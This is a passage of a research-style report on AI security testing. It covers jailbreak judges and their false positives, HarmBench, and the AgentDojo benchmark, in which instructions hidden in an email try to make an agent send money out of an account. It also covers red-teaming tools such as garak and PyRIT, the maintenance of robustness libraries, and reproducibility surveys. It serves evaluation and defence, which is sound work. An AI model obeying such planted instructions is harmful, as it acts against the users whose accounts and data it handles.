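This problem is worst for attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of N harmless replies is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is 63% for 1,000 replies and over 99.99% for 10,000. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the usual rule counts it as successful if the judge flags any of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying each success rate by the share of flagged replies that people also rated harmful. After this correction, the attack with the highest reported rate in one comparison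 had the lowest. The correction is crude, because a request with several flagged replies is more likely to contain a real failure than a request with only one. The team also suggests collecting several flagged replies before declaring success, which addresses this weakness directly.

Bin Safi found judges that missed harmful replies, while this study found judges that labeled harmless replies as harmful. Both findings can be right because the two studies used different judges and chose replies differently. Readers therefore can't correct published scores by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

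HarmBench's test items may also measure more than one ability. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined this using results for 81 language models on 398 text behaviours from HELM Safety, a suite of five safety benchmarks. They fitted statistical models to predict which language models would pass which items, then compared their log-loss on held-out results, where lower is better. The best statistical model with a single underlying ability scored 0.322, while one with separate abilities for direct requests, requests with background text, and copyright scored 0.258. Two language models with the same total may therefore fail in different ways. For example, one could be good at refusing dangerous requests but often reproduce copyrighted song lyrics.

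Many datasets also borrow from each other. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners complained that AdvBench contains many prompts that differ only superficially. Those who reused existing datasets rarely questioned the definitions of harm that came with them. JailbreakBench's makers tried to avoid duplicates but took 18 of their 100 behaviours from AdvBench.

HarmBench remains in use despite all this. Using the HELM Safety release available in June 2026, Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench was the only one of the four refusal datasets they considered that still separated the models. Models passed 67% of its items, compared with 92% to 94% in the other three. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) built a new dataset around 320 HarmBench behaviours. However, HELM Safety averages scores from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B instead of using HarmBench's judge,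 so its "HarmBench score" measures something different from the one in the 2024 paper, even though the questions are the same. The best-documented uses of JailbreakBench come from its first two months, when several groups, including Google's Gemini team, used its behaviours, stored prompts or judge instructions.

### Testing what an agent does

*AgentDojo*, a benchmark from ETH Zurich, tests how well agents resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. It launched with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests, set in simulated versions of an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and the chat program Slack (*AgentDojo*, 2024).

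Each test pairs a legitimate task with a planted one. When the agent finishes, a short program inspects the simulated environment to see, for instance, whether money has left the account. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes these checks as a way to avoid unreliable judges. The checks give the same result every time, but they can only detect outcomes that a programmer thought to check for, and they wouldn't help if the agent's failure were writing something harmful.

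AgentDojo also runs each planted task on its own, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure to obey the hidden instruction is weak evidence that it is secure, since it may simply be unable to use the banking software.

The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* ran it on 13 models from six providers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks* counts over 900 pairs of tasks, well above the original 629, probably because the project has grown. As with the image libraries, scores need to be reported with a version number.

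### Scanners and frameworks

Benchmarks use the same questions for everyone, but security teams more often want to test their own chatbot or agent. Several open tools help them do this.

garak, which NVIDIA maintains, is the closest to an off-the-shelf scanner. *garak* (2024) compares it with Nmap, a program that sends messages across a network and learns from the responses which machines and services are there. A generator connects garak to the system under test, and probes send it prompts. Buffs can alter those prompts on the way, and detectors examine the replies for signs of failure. A component called the harness decides which probes to run and passes their results to the right detectors. Because the parts are separate, someone can add a probe without touching the rest. It also means that every result depends on a detector, with all the difficulties that judges have.

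Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for people who want to write their own tests. It supplies parts that a red team, a group that tries to make a system misbehave, can combine in a Python script. The parts include connections to many kinds of model, stores of prompts, converters that rewrite the prompts, and scorers that judge the replies. A script can hold a conversation over several turns and choose each message based on the last reply. *PyRIT* (2024) reports that Microsoft's red team had used the toolkit in more than 100 operations, including tests of its Copilot assistants and the Phi-3 models.

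Promptfoo is for developers, who list prompts, models and expected results in a configuration file. The tool then runs all the combinations. A company can have it run automatically whenever someone changes the code, like an ordinary software test.

Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and covers evaluation in general, including tests of what a model can do. An Inspect task consists of a dataset, a solver that determines how the model works through each item, and a scorer. The same structure works for an exam or a security test.

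PyRIT, Promptfoo, Inspect and garak all had code changes in early November 2026, while AgentDojo's most recent change was in June. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison by the security product directory Agent Security Index, took these dates from the projects' GitHub pages on 9 November.

| Tool | Maintainer | Licence | Latest release | Last commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 16 October 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
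| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 4 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 25 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 7 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | MIT | 27 October 2025 | 2 June 2026 |

### Tools built on other tools

In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, which builds on its open-source tool PyRIT. According to The Hacker News, engineers write RAMPART tests in Pytest, a standard Python testing program, and supply an adapter that connects their agent to it. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, said that PyRIT suits security researchers probing a finished system, while RAMPART is for engineers who are still building one. Engineers can turn a flaw found by the red team into a test that runs after every later change. Because this reuse happened inside one company, Microsoft might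 have managed it without publishing PyRIT.

Mozilla's 0DIN scanner is better evidence for the value of publication, because it uses another organisation's tool, garak, as its engine. Mozilla added a graphical interface, scheduled scans, comparisons between models, and reports. In *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, Mozilla announced that the scanner would be free under the Apache 2.0 licence with 179 community probes, although it keeps nearly 500 others for paying customers. Mozilla's engineers presumably did not have to write connections to all the models or a system for running probes, but they may also have inherited any mistakes in the parts they reused.

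According to NVIDIA's *garak* site, many companies have built successful products on the tool, though the site doesn't give a number. NVIDIA also packages garak for use with its own evaluation software. The software company Red Hat published a beginner's guide, *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), which shows readers new to the term "jailbreak" how to scan a model on hardware they already own. A guide like this supports the idea that shared tools make the field easier to enter, at least for people who want to run tests, but it doesn't show that newcomers go on to make discoveries.

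### Who owns the testers

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. The deal was then still subject to closing conditions, but Promptfoo now describes itself on its project page as part of OpenAI and says the tool is still open source under the MIT licence. OpenAI has promised to continue the open project.

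The main argument for corporate ownership is that a company can pay staff to maintain a tool. Attack tools for language models need constant work because new models and attacks keep appearing. The three corporate tools in the table all had commits within three days of the November check. PyRIT's developers also work alongside a red team that uses it, so they are likely to hear about faults quickly. But the government-backed Inspect is just as active, so companies aren't the only possible source of steady funding. AgentDojo's slower pace may only mean that a benchmark needs fewer changes than a scanner.

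The objection is that OpenAI now controls Promptfoo, a tool that its customers use to test OpenAI's models and those of its rivals. This matters even if nobody falsifies a result, because the owner decides which tests run by default, which new attacks get a test first, and which bugs can wait. OpenAI could also learn about a weakness in its own models before a test for it reaches the public. Sacra, an investment research firm, argues in *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* that companies using several providers' models may prefer a neutral supplier, even though Promptfoo still works with all the main providers. One of the alternatives it names, SPLX, has also been sold, but its buyer, Zscaler, is a security company with less of a stake in how any particular model scores.

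The open licence is a partial safeguard. Anyone can read the tests, compare today's defaults with those from before the sale, and start an independent copy if they dislike the changes. The public commit history would probably show if OpenAI removed or softened a test that embarrassed it, but not if OpenAI decided against writing one. An independent copy would also need maintainers, and the people who know the code best now work for OpenAI.

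The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* treats the purchase as part of a commercial contest to secure business agents. It notes that OpenAI's own code-security product became more widely available on the day of the announcement, and that Anthropic had launched a similar product in February.

Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the field's public models and datasets, is also changing owners. The Next Web reported in September 2026, in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, that NVIDIA had promised to leave the site open. JailbreakBench keeps its labelled replies there and accepts requests to add a model only if the model is publicly available there. The dataset from *Relevance as a Vulnerability* is there too, behind a form on which researchers must identify themselves. NVIDIA, which also releases its own models, will own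 both a leading scanner and the site where many people get the models they scan. Researchers can copy public files elsewhere, but links, access controls and submission systems are harder to move.

Conflicts of interest existed before these purchases. Microsoft tests its Copilots with its own tool, PyRIT, which is reasonable for internal quality control but would be much weaker as outside assurance. Judge models raise the same issue. HELM Safety uses an OpenAI model as one of its two judges, and 21 of the 81 models it ranks are OpenAI's. A buyer who wants independent evidence needs to check who owns both the tool and the judge.

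### Adoption and robustness

Plenty of evidence shows that people use these tools. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, claim in their announcement *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used Promptfoo, 130,000 of them every month, and that teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies rely on it. A company counts toward that last figure even if only one small team uses the tool. According to the Agent Security Index, Promptfoo had about 27,000 GitHub stars in November 2026, garak 10,000, PyRIT 4,800, Inspect 3,200 and AgentDojo 1,000. Starring a project takes one click, so stars measure interest more than use.

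Named uses in real evaluations are better evidence. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how PyRIT helped Microsoft's red team move from entirely manual testing to partly automated testing, which let it test more broadly and estimate how often a failure occurs. The clearest link to government is that the UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect. The institute very likely runs its own evaluations on Inspect, but a release history doesn't record which tests it ran on which models.

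None of these figures shows that a model became harder to attack. To show that, someone would have to test a system, fix what the tool found, and test it again with attacks the developers hadn't seen. Mozilla comes close when it says that six of its probes worked against real products before it "closed the loop", but it gives no before-and-after results. The high pass rates on HELM Safety's easier datasets suggest that models have become good at refusing plain harmful requests, but developers had many reasons to work on that even without open tools.

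The best direct evidence comes from the HarmBench paper. Mazeika's team used the benchmark to develop a form of adversarial training and applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model. The attack used in training then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, which had been among the most robust open models. The trained model resisted every other attack better than the untrained version, but the gain was smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training. The same team designed the defence, the benchmark and the judge, so a fair test of the defence would need an outsider to try a new attack on it.

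## How long the tools stay maintained

The main tools for testing language models were still under active development in November 2026, but most of the older libraries for image classifiers now see little development. A study from August 2026 found that only five of 28 open-source robustness tools on GitHub had changed in the previous six months.

Attack libraries depend on other software that keeps changing. If nobody updates a library, it may stop working with current models, and it won't include newer attacks. A tester who relies on it could then overestimate a model's robustness.

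### Five active tools out of 28

The researchers began with 11 tools from an earlier comparison, including CleverHans, Foolbox and ART. They drew 43 search terms from those tools' documentation and code, searched GitHub for each one, and kept at most the top ten repositories and top ten code results. They inspected the resulting 334 new candidates by hand and rejected 317, mostly because they were things like course assignments, loose scripts or code that only reproduced one paper. The remaining 17 brought the total to 28 tools.

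They recorded each tool's status on 21 January 2026, counting a tool as active if its main branch had a commit (a recorded code change) in the previous 180 days. Five tools were active and 22 were inactive. The owner of the remaining tool, PromptBench, had archived its repository, making it read-only.

The table lists the five active tools, followed by some of the better-known inactive ones.

| Tool | Status | First and last commit | Stars | Contributors to date |
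|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | active | 2017–2025 | 5,784 | 109 |
| SecML-Malware | active | 2019–2025 | 242 | 6 |
| SecML-Torch | active | 2023–2025 | 102 | 10 |
| LLMart | active | 2024–2025 | 44 | 4 |
| ASTRA-RL | active | 2025 | 25 | 7 |
| CleverHans | inactive | 2016–2023 | 6,402 | 108 |
| TextAttack | inactive | 2019–2025 | 3,348 | 56 |
| Foolbox | inactive | 2017–2024 | 2,936 | 32 |
| AutoAttack | inactive | 2020–2023 | 733 | 15 |
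| DEEPSEC | inactive | 2019 | 226 | 1 |

CleverHans has more stars than ART and about the same number of contributors, but its last commit was in 2023. Stars and contributors add up over a project's whole life, so they are a poor guide to whether anyone is working on it now. The four active tools other than ART have only 413 stars between them.

People still use CleverHans, though Ecosyste.ms recorded no commits to it in a year. The site also recorded 1,707 downloads in a month and 134 public repositories that depend on the library. The README still describes it as "under continual development" and lists PyTorch 1.7 and TensorFlow 2.4, both from 2020, among the versions the maintainers test.

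According to the study's text, 22 of the 28 tools (78.6%) came from academia, but its table labels only 20 as academic, with seven from companies and one from an individual. Going by the table, three of the 20 academic tools and two of the seven company tools were active. These numbers are too small to show that companies maintain tools better. Two of the three active academic tools come from the laboratory that developed the secml library.

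### Estimating a project's lifespan

It is harder than it looks to say how long these projects usually last, because some are still going. Leaving out the active ones would make the typical lifespan look too short. Treating them as if they had ended on the day of the count would have the same effect. The researchers used the Kaplan-Meier estimate, a method from medical statistics that counts each project for as long as anyone has been able to observe it:

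$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

S(t) is the estimated chance that a project is still active at age t. Each tᵢ is an age at which at least one project lapsed, dᵢ is the number of projects that lapsed at that age, and nᵢ is the number that researchers were still observing just before then.

Take five projects. Three go inactive after 1, 2 and 4 years, and two are still active at ages 3 and 5.

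- At one year, one of five lapses, so the estimate falls to 4/5, or 0.8.
- At two years, one of the remaining four lapses, so it falls to 0.8 × 3/4, or 0.6.
- At three years, nothing lapses. One active project leaves the count because it is only three years old and nobody knows what it will do next.
- At four years, one of the remaining two lapses, so the estimate falls to 0.6 × 1/2, or 0.3.

The median lifespan is the age at which the estimate first falls to 0.5 or less, which is four years here. As the last step shows, one lapse changes the estimate a lot when few projects are left, so the researchers advise caution about their figures beyond five years.

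The paper contains two conflicting sets of results. One passage gives a median time to inactivity of 3.39 years, with 92.44% of projects still active after one year and 30.42% after five. The next paragraph gives a median of 2.89 years, with 85.7% active after one year and 25.5% after five.

The two medians are 5.9 months, or 180 days, apart. In the shorter one, a project probably counts as lapsed on the day of its last commit, while in the longer one it counts as lapsed 180 days later, as the study's definition requires. The samples also seem to differ. The 85.7% figure equals 24/28, so that calculation probably included PromptBench, although the paper's method excludes it. The 92.44% figure fits the 27 tools that remain without PromptBench if one lapses, one new tool that is still active leaves the count, and then one of the other 25 lapses, which gives 26/27 × 24/25.

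If this is right, the 2.89-year results are left over from an earlier version of the analysis. The 3.39-year results are better to cite because they match the stated method and the paper's conclusion repeats them, though it is worth checking for a corrected version first. Either way, a typical tool gets about three years of development, which is shorter than many PhDs.

### The work of keeping a tool running

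To see what maintainers spend their time on, the researchers searched the tools' issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes) for nine expressions. Seven returned results. In a manual check of 120 matches, 118 concerned maintenance.

| Expression | Matches | Median days to close | Mean days to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| changelog | 530 | 1.5 | 24.9 |
| API | 320 | 4.9 | 54.4 |
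| deprecation | 104 | 2.4 | 22.1 |
| refactor | 77 | 1.2 | 22.7 |
| integration | 57 | 3.6 | 35.0 |
| backward compatibility | 16 | 32.8 | 50.6 |
| endpoint | 10 | 15.1 | 47.9 |

An API is the set of functions one program offers to others. Developers deprecate a function when they warn users that they will remove it. They refactor code when they reorganise it without changing what it does. Backward compatibility means programs written for an old version still work with the new one.

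Maintainers close most of these requests within days, but a few take many months and pull the means far above the medians. The times also exclude requests that were still open, including 26 for "API" alone. Some of those may have been waiting longer than any closed request.

ART's release notes list typical maintenance changes. Version 1.19.0 replaced a deprecated function (NewReleases, *ART 1.19.0*). Version 1.20.0 removed support for MXNet and TensorFlow 1, along with the attacks that worked only in those frameworks (NewReleases, *ART 1.20.0*). Dropping an old framework makes a library easier to maintain, but re-testing a defence written in that framework then requires an older release of the library.

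Bots do some of the maintenance work. In a July 2025 copy of ART's statistics, Ecosyste.ms counted 135 pull requests over the past year, 101 of them from bots. Bots that update dependencies usually paste the new version's changelog into their pull requests, which may be why "changelog" ranks first in the table. A maintainer still has to check that each update doesn't break anything.

The average time to close an issue doesn't separate active tools from inactive ones. It was 173 days for ART (across 903 closed issues), 149 for Foolbox and 80 for CleverHans. A project that people still rely on may get more difficult issues.

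### What the inactive label can hide

A tool can go without commits because it is finished. AutoAttack last changed in 2023, which is mostly an advantage for RobustBench, since changing the attacks would make new scores incomparable with old ones. DEEPSEC is also labelled inactive, but Carlini found serious flaws in it. The researchers acknowledge that the label covers both cases and say that an inactive tool may be perfectly usable.

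The 180-day limit also has a large effect on how many tools count as active. Six of the inactive tools, including TextAttack and DeepRobust, had commits in 2025, but only before late July. With a cutoff at the start of 2025, 11 of the 28 tools would count as active instead of five.

By the middle of 2026, ART itself was close to being inactive under the study's rule. OpenTrain, a directory of research code, checked the repository on 9 June and dated the last change to 12 December 2025, 180 days earlier by its count. Unless someone committed new code that week, ART would soon have counted as inactive too, leaving no active tool with more than a few hundred stars. Beam, which tracks AI projects, labelled ART "dying", while LFX Insights, the Linux Foundation's monitoring site, labelled it active and reported consistent commits. LFX still rated ART's health as only "fair", largely because of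 slow development.

The study's statistical comparisons are weak because only five tools were active. Over two years, active tools had a median of 144 commits and seven contributors, while the medians for inactive tools were zero. The difference in commits is expected because the researchers defined activity by recent commits. Six of the 12 measures still differed between the two groups after a correction for multiple comparisons, but all six count commits, contributors or closed requests, which naturally rise and fall together.

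Some of the data also looks wrong. The study's yearly table lists no ART pull requests as merged (accepted through GitHub's usual process) from 2019 to 2025, but RepositoryStats, in *Trusted-AI / adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2024), counted 1,148 over the project's life. The table also lists 254 ART requests from those years as still open, whereas RepositoryStats found nine. These mistakes don't affect the count of active tools, which depends only on commit dates, but the study's pull request figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

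The most important limitation is the choice of tools, which leaves out garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo, Inspect and RobustBench. The search covered only Python projects, which would explain why Promptfoo is missing. Its search terms came from older libraries, so it may have missed tools described in terms of red teaming instead of adversarial robustness. RobustBench would probably have counted as inactive, since its last code change was in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. The other four were very likely active, so adding all five would raise the share of active tools from 18% to 27% (nine of 33).

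The sample is also biased in the other direction, because the search favoured repositories with many stars and the screening removed code that accompanied a single paper. Ordinary research code is probably even less well maintained than these 28 tools. The study therefore describes the established libraries for attacking classifiers fairly well, but not the whole field.

### Fairness tools do slightly better

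The study borrowed its design from *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025), in which Mim, Vares and colleagues examined tools that detect and reduce bias in machine-learning models. They classed 32.2% of the projects as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived, and reported that 53% became inactive within three years.

Fairness tools appear better maintained than robustness tools, with almost twice the share of active projects. However, Mim and colleagues identified active projects with a classifier rather than a fixed rule. They trained it on 1,003 repositories that earlier researchers had labelled, using features such as a project's contributors, issues and longest gap between commits. A project with little or no activity for six months could therefore still be classed as active. Their paper also gives the number of tools as 50, 61 and 62 in different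 places, but its percentages fit a total of 59.

Companies produced 43% of the fairness tools but a quarter or less of the robustness tools, and company projects had the steadiest activity. That could explain some of the gap, although Mim's team also found academic and individual projects that had lasted. The safest conclusion is that robustness tools are not unusual, since most open tools in both fields stop changing within a few years.

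### Why maintainers stop

Neither team interviewed maintainers, so there is little direct evidence about why people stop. Some comes from the README of CleverHans, whose maintainers write that they prefer not to add tutorials because "every line of code requires ongoing testing and maintenance indefinitely". They promise six months' warning before changing the main library's interface, but say they may simply delete broken code from the examples folder. They were trying to limit their work while the project was still active, and they don't explain why the commits later stopped.

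A library with many contributors can still depend on two people. CleverHans has 130 committers, but Goodfellow and Papernot made about half of its 2,476 commits, according to Ecosyste.ms, and the README names them as former maintainers. A laboratory at the University of Toronto then took over. Version 4.0.0, which added support for PyTorch and JAX, came out under the laboratory's name in 2021, so the handover kept the project going for a while.

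Academic incentives are another likely reason that maintenance stops. A researcher can publish a paper about a new library, but rarely about repairing an old one. Of the 28 robustness tools, 20 have an accompanying paper. DEEPSEC is an extreme case, with five commits, all made by one person in the year its paper appeared. Work on Robustness Gym and TextFlint stopped the year after each tool's first commit. These histories are consistent with students moving on after finishing the paper, but nobody has recorded when the developers left or when their funding ended.

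The same incentives may explain why there are so many overlapping libraries. About 89% of the attacks in the 28 tools are evasion attacks, which alter a model's input to make it fail. Attacks that poison the training data or steal the model are much rarer. If some of the effort behind the newer libraries had gone into Foolbox or CleverHans, researchers might now have fewer tools in better condition. But a new library can be built for a new framework from the start, and having several libraries lets researchers check one implementation against another.

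### Foundations, companies and grants

IBM donated ART to the Linux Foundation's AI body, now LF AI & Data, in June 2020. ART entered at the incubation stage, which is for new projects, and graduated in February 2022. It is the best test so far of whether a foundation can keep a robustness library maintained.

A foundation can hold a project independently of the company that started it and give outsiders a say in how it is run. The Linux Foundation hosts ART's website and three mailing lists, one of them for technical governance. This reduces the risk that one owner will close the project or change its licence, but the foundation doesn't supply programmers. IBM Research says its team still leads development. LFX Insights lists contributors from 126 organisations but only three active maintainers with the right to approve changes, and gives a median response time of 30 days.

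Graduation is also weak evidence of later activity. A February 2025 copy of *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox Home*, the project's wiki page at LF AI & Data, listed nobody who had been active there in almost three years, or since about the time ART graduated. Development happens on GitHub, so a neglected wiki isn't a serious problem, but for someone choosing a tool, recent commits are a better guide than graduated status. ART has lasted longer than most of its rivals, but the foundation may not be the reason, because the project was already unusually large and well staffed before the transfer.

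Company staffing probably matters more, but only while the company remains interested. IBM also made URET, which was inactive in January 2026, as were Microsoft's Counterfit and Borealis AI's AdverTorch. Microsoft also made PromptBench, which has been archived. The companies behind garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo have stronger reasons to maintain them, because they use the tools on their own products or build commercial services around them. A company can more easily drop a library that mainly helps outside academics publish papers.

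Grants could pay for the routine work that companies and universities neglect. The repository study has no data on funding, so it can't show whether grant-funded tools last longer. A grant for building a tool tends to end at about the time the tool starts to need maintenance. Funders could instead pay for maintenance, perhaps starting with libraries that many projects depend on. Half of the tools lapse within about three and a half years, so a single three-year grant would not change much unless someone renewed it.

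### Pinned versions

Researchers can also protect themselves by pinning versions, which means recording the exact release of each package they used and installing the same releases later. CleverHans's maintainers ask users to report a numbered release, the attack and its settings. They advise anyone comparing a result with an earlier paper to use the same release as that paper. The repository study goes further and recommends keeping the exact commit, the date, the framework versions and a copy of the software environment.

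Preserving the original software environment takes very little effort and would make it easier to run old defences that need obsolete software. If the environment survives, researchers can still check a published score after everyone has abandoned the library.

Pinning can also cause trouble when a library limits which versions of its dependencies users can install. ART's requirements used to exclude newer versions of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning package, which made ART hard to install alongside software that needed them. Version 1.17.1 removed the limit to reduce such conflicts, according to Trusted-AI's *Releases* page. It is usually better for a library to accept a range of versions and for researchers to record the ones used in each experiment.

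Old versions also keep their security flaws. In 2026 two public databases listed flaws in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning jobs on groups of computers. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a function that runs the user's text for the loss function as Python code, so someone who controls that text can take over the machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31230*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a similar flaw in a script that runs FGSM.

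Both flaws affect releases up to 1.20.1, which releasealert.dev still listed as the newest in June 2026. Most researchers don't use the Kubeflow component and are not at risk. Those who do would have to get a fix from ART's few remaining maintainers or write one themselves. Running a pinned copy on an isolated machine that accepts no untrusted input is a sensible precaution.

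## Surveys of whether research code is shared, runs and gets used

Most released research code accompanies a single paper rather than belonging to a library, and the researchers who wrote it often move on to other work once the paper is out. The closest surveys of this kind of code cover papers from security conferences, which publish research on attacking machine-learning models alongside work on malware, passwords and web tracking.

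### How much of the code runs

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 papers published between 2013 and 2022 at the four leading security conferences, aiming to include every paper that trained a machine-learning model and reported its performance. They looked for code in the papers, on the authors' websites and through search engines, and found it for 298 papers (40%).

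They then tried to run all 298 repositories. A reviewer followed each one's instructions and spent up to an hour fixing problems. If the repository had training code but no trained model, the reviewer trained one for up to ten hours. The team counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. A second reviewer checked each outcome, and the team kept the more favourable one. The work took about eight person-years.

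| Outcome | Repositories | Share of the 298 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not run | 166 | 56% |
| Ran, but lacked arguments, files or outputs | 66 | 22% |
| Ran and gave different results | 11 | 4% |
| Ran and gave the same results | 59 | 20% |

These counts, taken from the paper's breakdown by conference, add up to 302 instead of 298, one too many for each conference. That probably explains why later papers disagree about how much of the code ran. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) gives 44%, which matches subtracting the 166 failures from 298 to get 132. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) gives 46%, which matches adding up the three kinds of repository that ran to get 136. The original paper mostly uses 44%, but uses 42% in one place. The safest figure to quote is 44%, with the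 added detail that only 59 of the 744 papers (8%) came with code that reproduced their results in the time allowed.

Outdated or unspecified software packages were the most common problem. Some repositories from as late as 2022 needed the first version of TensorFlow, which the agents in AutoAdvExBench also failed to handle. Other repositories lacked data or called functions from missing files. One had more than 70 files and no instructions, and its main program was commented out. Another ran but printed only "DONE!". A third had detailed instructions but no data, and collecting the data required a $1,000 oscilloscope.

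Only 17% of the repositories included a trained model, which Carlini and his co-authors had asked for in their 2019 advice on testing defences.

Many of the repositories contained a demonstration or a reusable tool and were never meant to regenerate the paper's tables, and an hour is a short time to spend on someone else's research code. The failures therefore don't show that four fifths of the published results were false. Olszewski and colleagues report that Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher, had a much higher success rate without using the original code. He wrote his own from the descriptions in 255 papers and reproduced 62% of them. The two samples differ a great deal, but his result suggests that a broken repository is weak evidence against a paper's findings. Sometimes an exact repeat is impossible. *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025), an article from FICS, the University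 of Florida's cybersecurity institute, gives the example of fields whose data depend on time.

Olszewski and colleagues don't report what fraction of their 744 papers concern robustness. They selected papers that used machine learning in any way, so their results describe security research that uses machine learning and may not hold for robustness papers. They published a spreadsheet with links to every paper, so someone could sort the papers by topic and calculate separate figures. The closest existing figure comes from AutoAdvExBench, whose builders got the code working for about a fifth of defence papers, but they used a different standard for "working" and allowed more time.

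### What artifact committees change

In 2020, USENIX Security, one of the four conferences, set up an artifact evaluation committee, a group of volunteers who try out the code and data from accepted papers. By 2022 the conference awarded separate badges for artifacts that were available, were functional, and reproduced the paper's results.

Olszewski and colleagues tested whether papers shared code more often from 2020 onwards. They shuffled the data between the before and after groups 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups showed a larger gap than the real ones. This happened 6.8% of the time, so they concluded that the difference was not statistically significant.

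This is a weak test of whether committees work. USENIX Security was the only one of the four conferences with a committee before 2023, so the "after" group includes three conferences that had none, which would dilute any effect at USENIX. The sample may also have been too small. The paper's description suggests that the team shuffled whole years. If so, there are only 120 ways to choose three years out of ten, and the p-value could not have fallen below 1/120, or about 0.8%. Even a large effect could not then have reached 0.5%, which the team mentions as the level at which modern experts begin to see significance.

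Keita and Homan write that committees made no significant difference to availability or functionality, but the original team tested only availability. The original team did notice that code submitted to the USENIX committee seemed to work more often than code that wasn't, but they had too few cases to test the difference statistically. Authors also choose whether to submit their code, and those whose code already works have more reason to do so.

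The team also rechecked 19 artifacts from 2022 and agreed with the committee's badges for 15 of them. Most disagreements arose because software packages had changed or the committee had data that the public couldn't get. A badge therefore reflects what a committee managed to do at the time, and the code may stop working later.

Participation has grown quickly since then. At NDSS, another of the four conferences, the number of evaluated artifacts rose from 38 in 2024 to 63 in 2025 and 114 in 2026, according to *NDSS — Artifact Evaluation*. The 2026 committee certified that 70 of the 114 (61%) reproduced their papers' results. That is three times the 20% in the 2023 survey, but the NDSS authors chose to submit their code for inspection, whereas the survey covered everything its team could find.

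Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger survey, *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*. They built a program that finds links to code and data in the text of papers, and applied it to close to 9,000 papers from the same four conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily over the period, with large differences between subfields. Recent changes in conference policy did not consistently increase sharing, but they coincided with a move towards more stable hosting services. This is consistent with sharing having spread anyway, and with conferences having a clearer influence on how people shared than on whether they did. The program doesn't run the code, so the survey can't show whether working code became more common.

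Conferences are now trying stronger rules. In its 2026 call for artifacts, USENIX expects authors to make their artifacts available when they submit the paper, and it checks availability again after acceptance. Testing whether the code runs and reproduces the results remains optional.

### Whether the code produced the printed numbers

Public code can run perfectly and still not be the code that produced a paper's results. Keita and Homan give the example of an author who submits working code that produces plausible results but reports better numbers from a different run. An evaluator whose results roughly matched the paper's would have no reason to object.

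Their remedy is a signed record of the original experiment. A separate program watches the run and records digital fingerprints of the code and settings, the computer's activity, the output and the final figures. An independent service then signs the record with a key that the author doesn't hold. Changing a figure in the record later invalidates the signature, and readers can compare the signed figures with those in the paper. In principle, passing off an altered record would require breaking the signature scheme or the fingerprinting method, both of which are practically impossible to break.

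The system can't detect experiments run without the watching program, so an author could still try many versions in private and repeat only the best one under observation. Keita and Homan also have an interest in the proposal, since they have built such a system, K-Veritas, and want conferences to require such records.

Honest records would solve only part of the problem in robustness testing, because most of the inflated claims about defences came from weak attacks that researchers had really run. Athalye's team, for example, reproduced one of the published figures for thermometer encoding before lowering it with a better attack. A signed record of the original experiment would have been genuine, and a committee could fairly have given the experiment a badge for reproduced results. Olszewski and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their survey, where code that faithfully repeats a mistake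 counts as a success.

### Language models as checkers

Checking code by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate part of it. Heye and colleagues built a three-stage toolkit and tested the first two stages on the data from the 2023 survey.

The first stage predicts from the text alone whether a paper is reproducible. To prepare it, the team gave a language model a set of sample texts twice, once with a prompt describing papers that are easy to reproduce and once with a prompt describing papers that are hard to reproduce. They recorded the model's internal state each time as a vector, a long list of numbers, and took the differences between each pair. They then found the direction v̂ in which those differences varied most. A new paper with internal state v gets the score

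$$s = \frac{v \cdot \hat{v}}{\lVert \hat{v} \rVert}$$

which measures how far its vector points in that direction.

In the second stage, an agent is given the paper and its code and tries to get the code running in an isolated environment. It enters commands, reads the error messages and tries again. The third stage checks for common flaws in experimental design, such as unrepresentative data.

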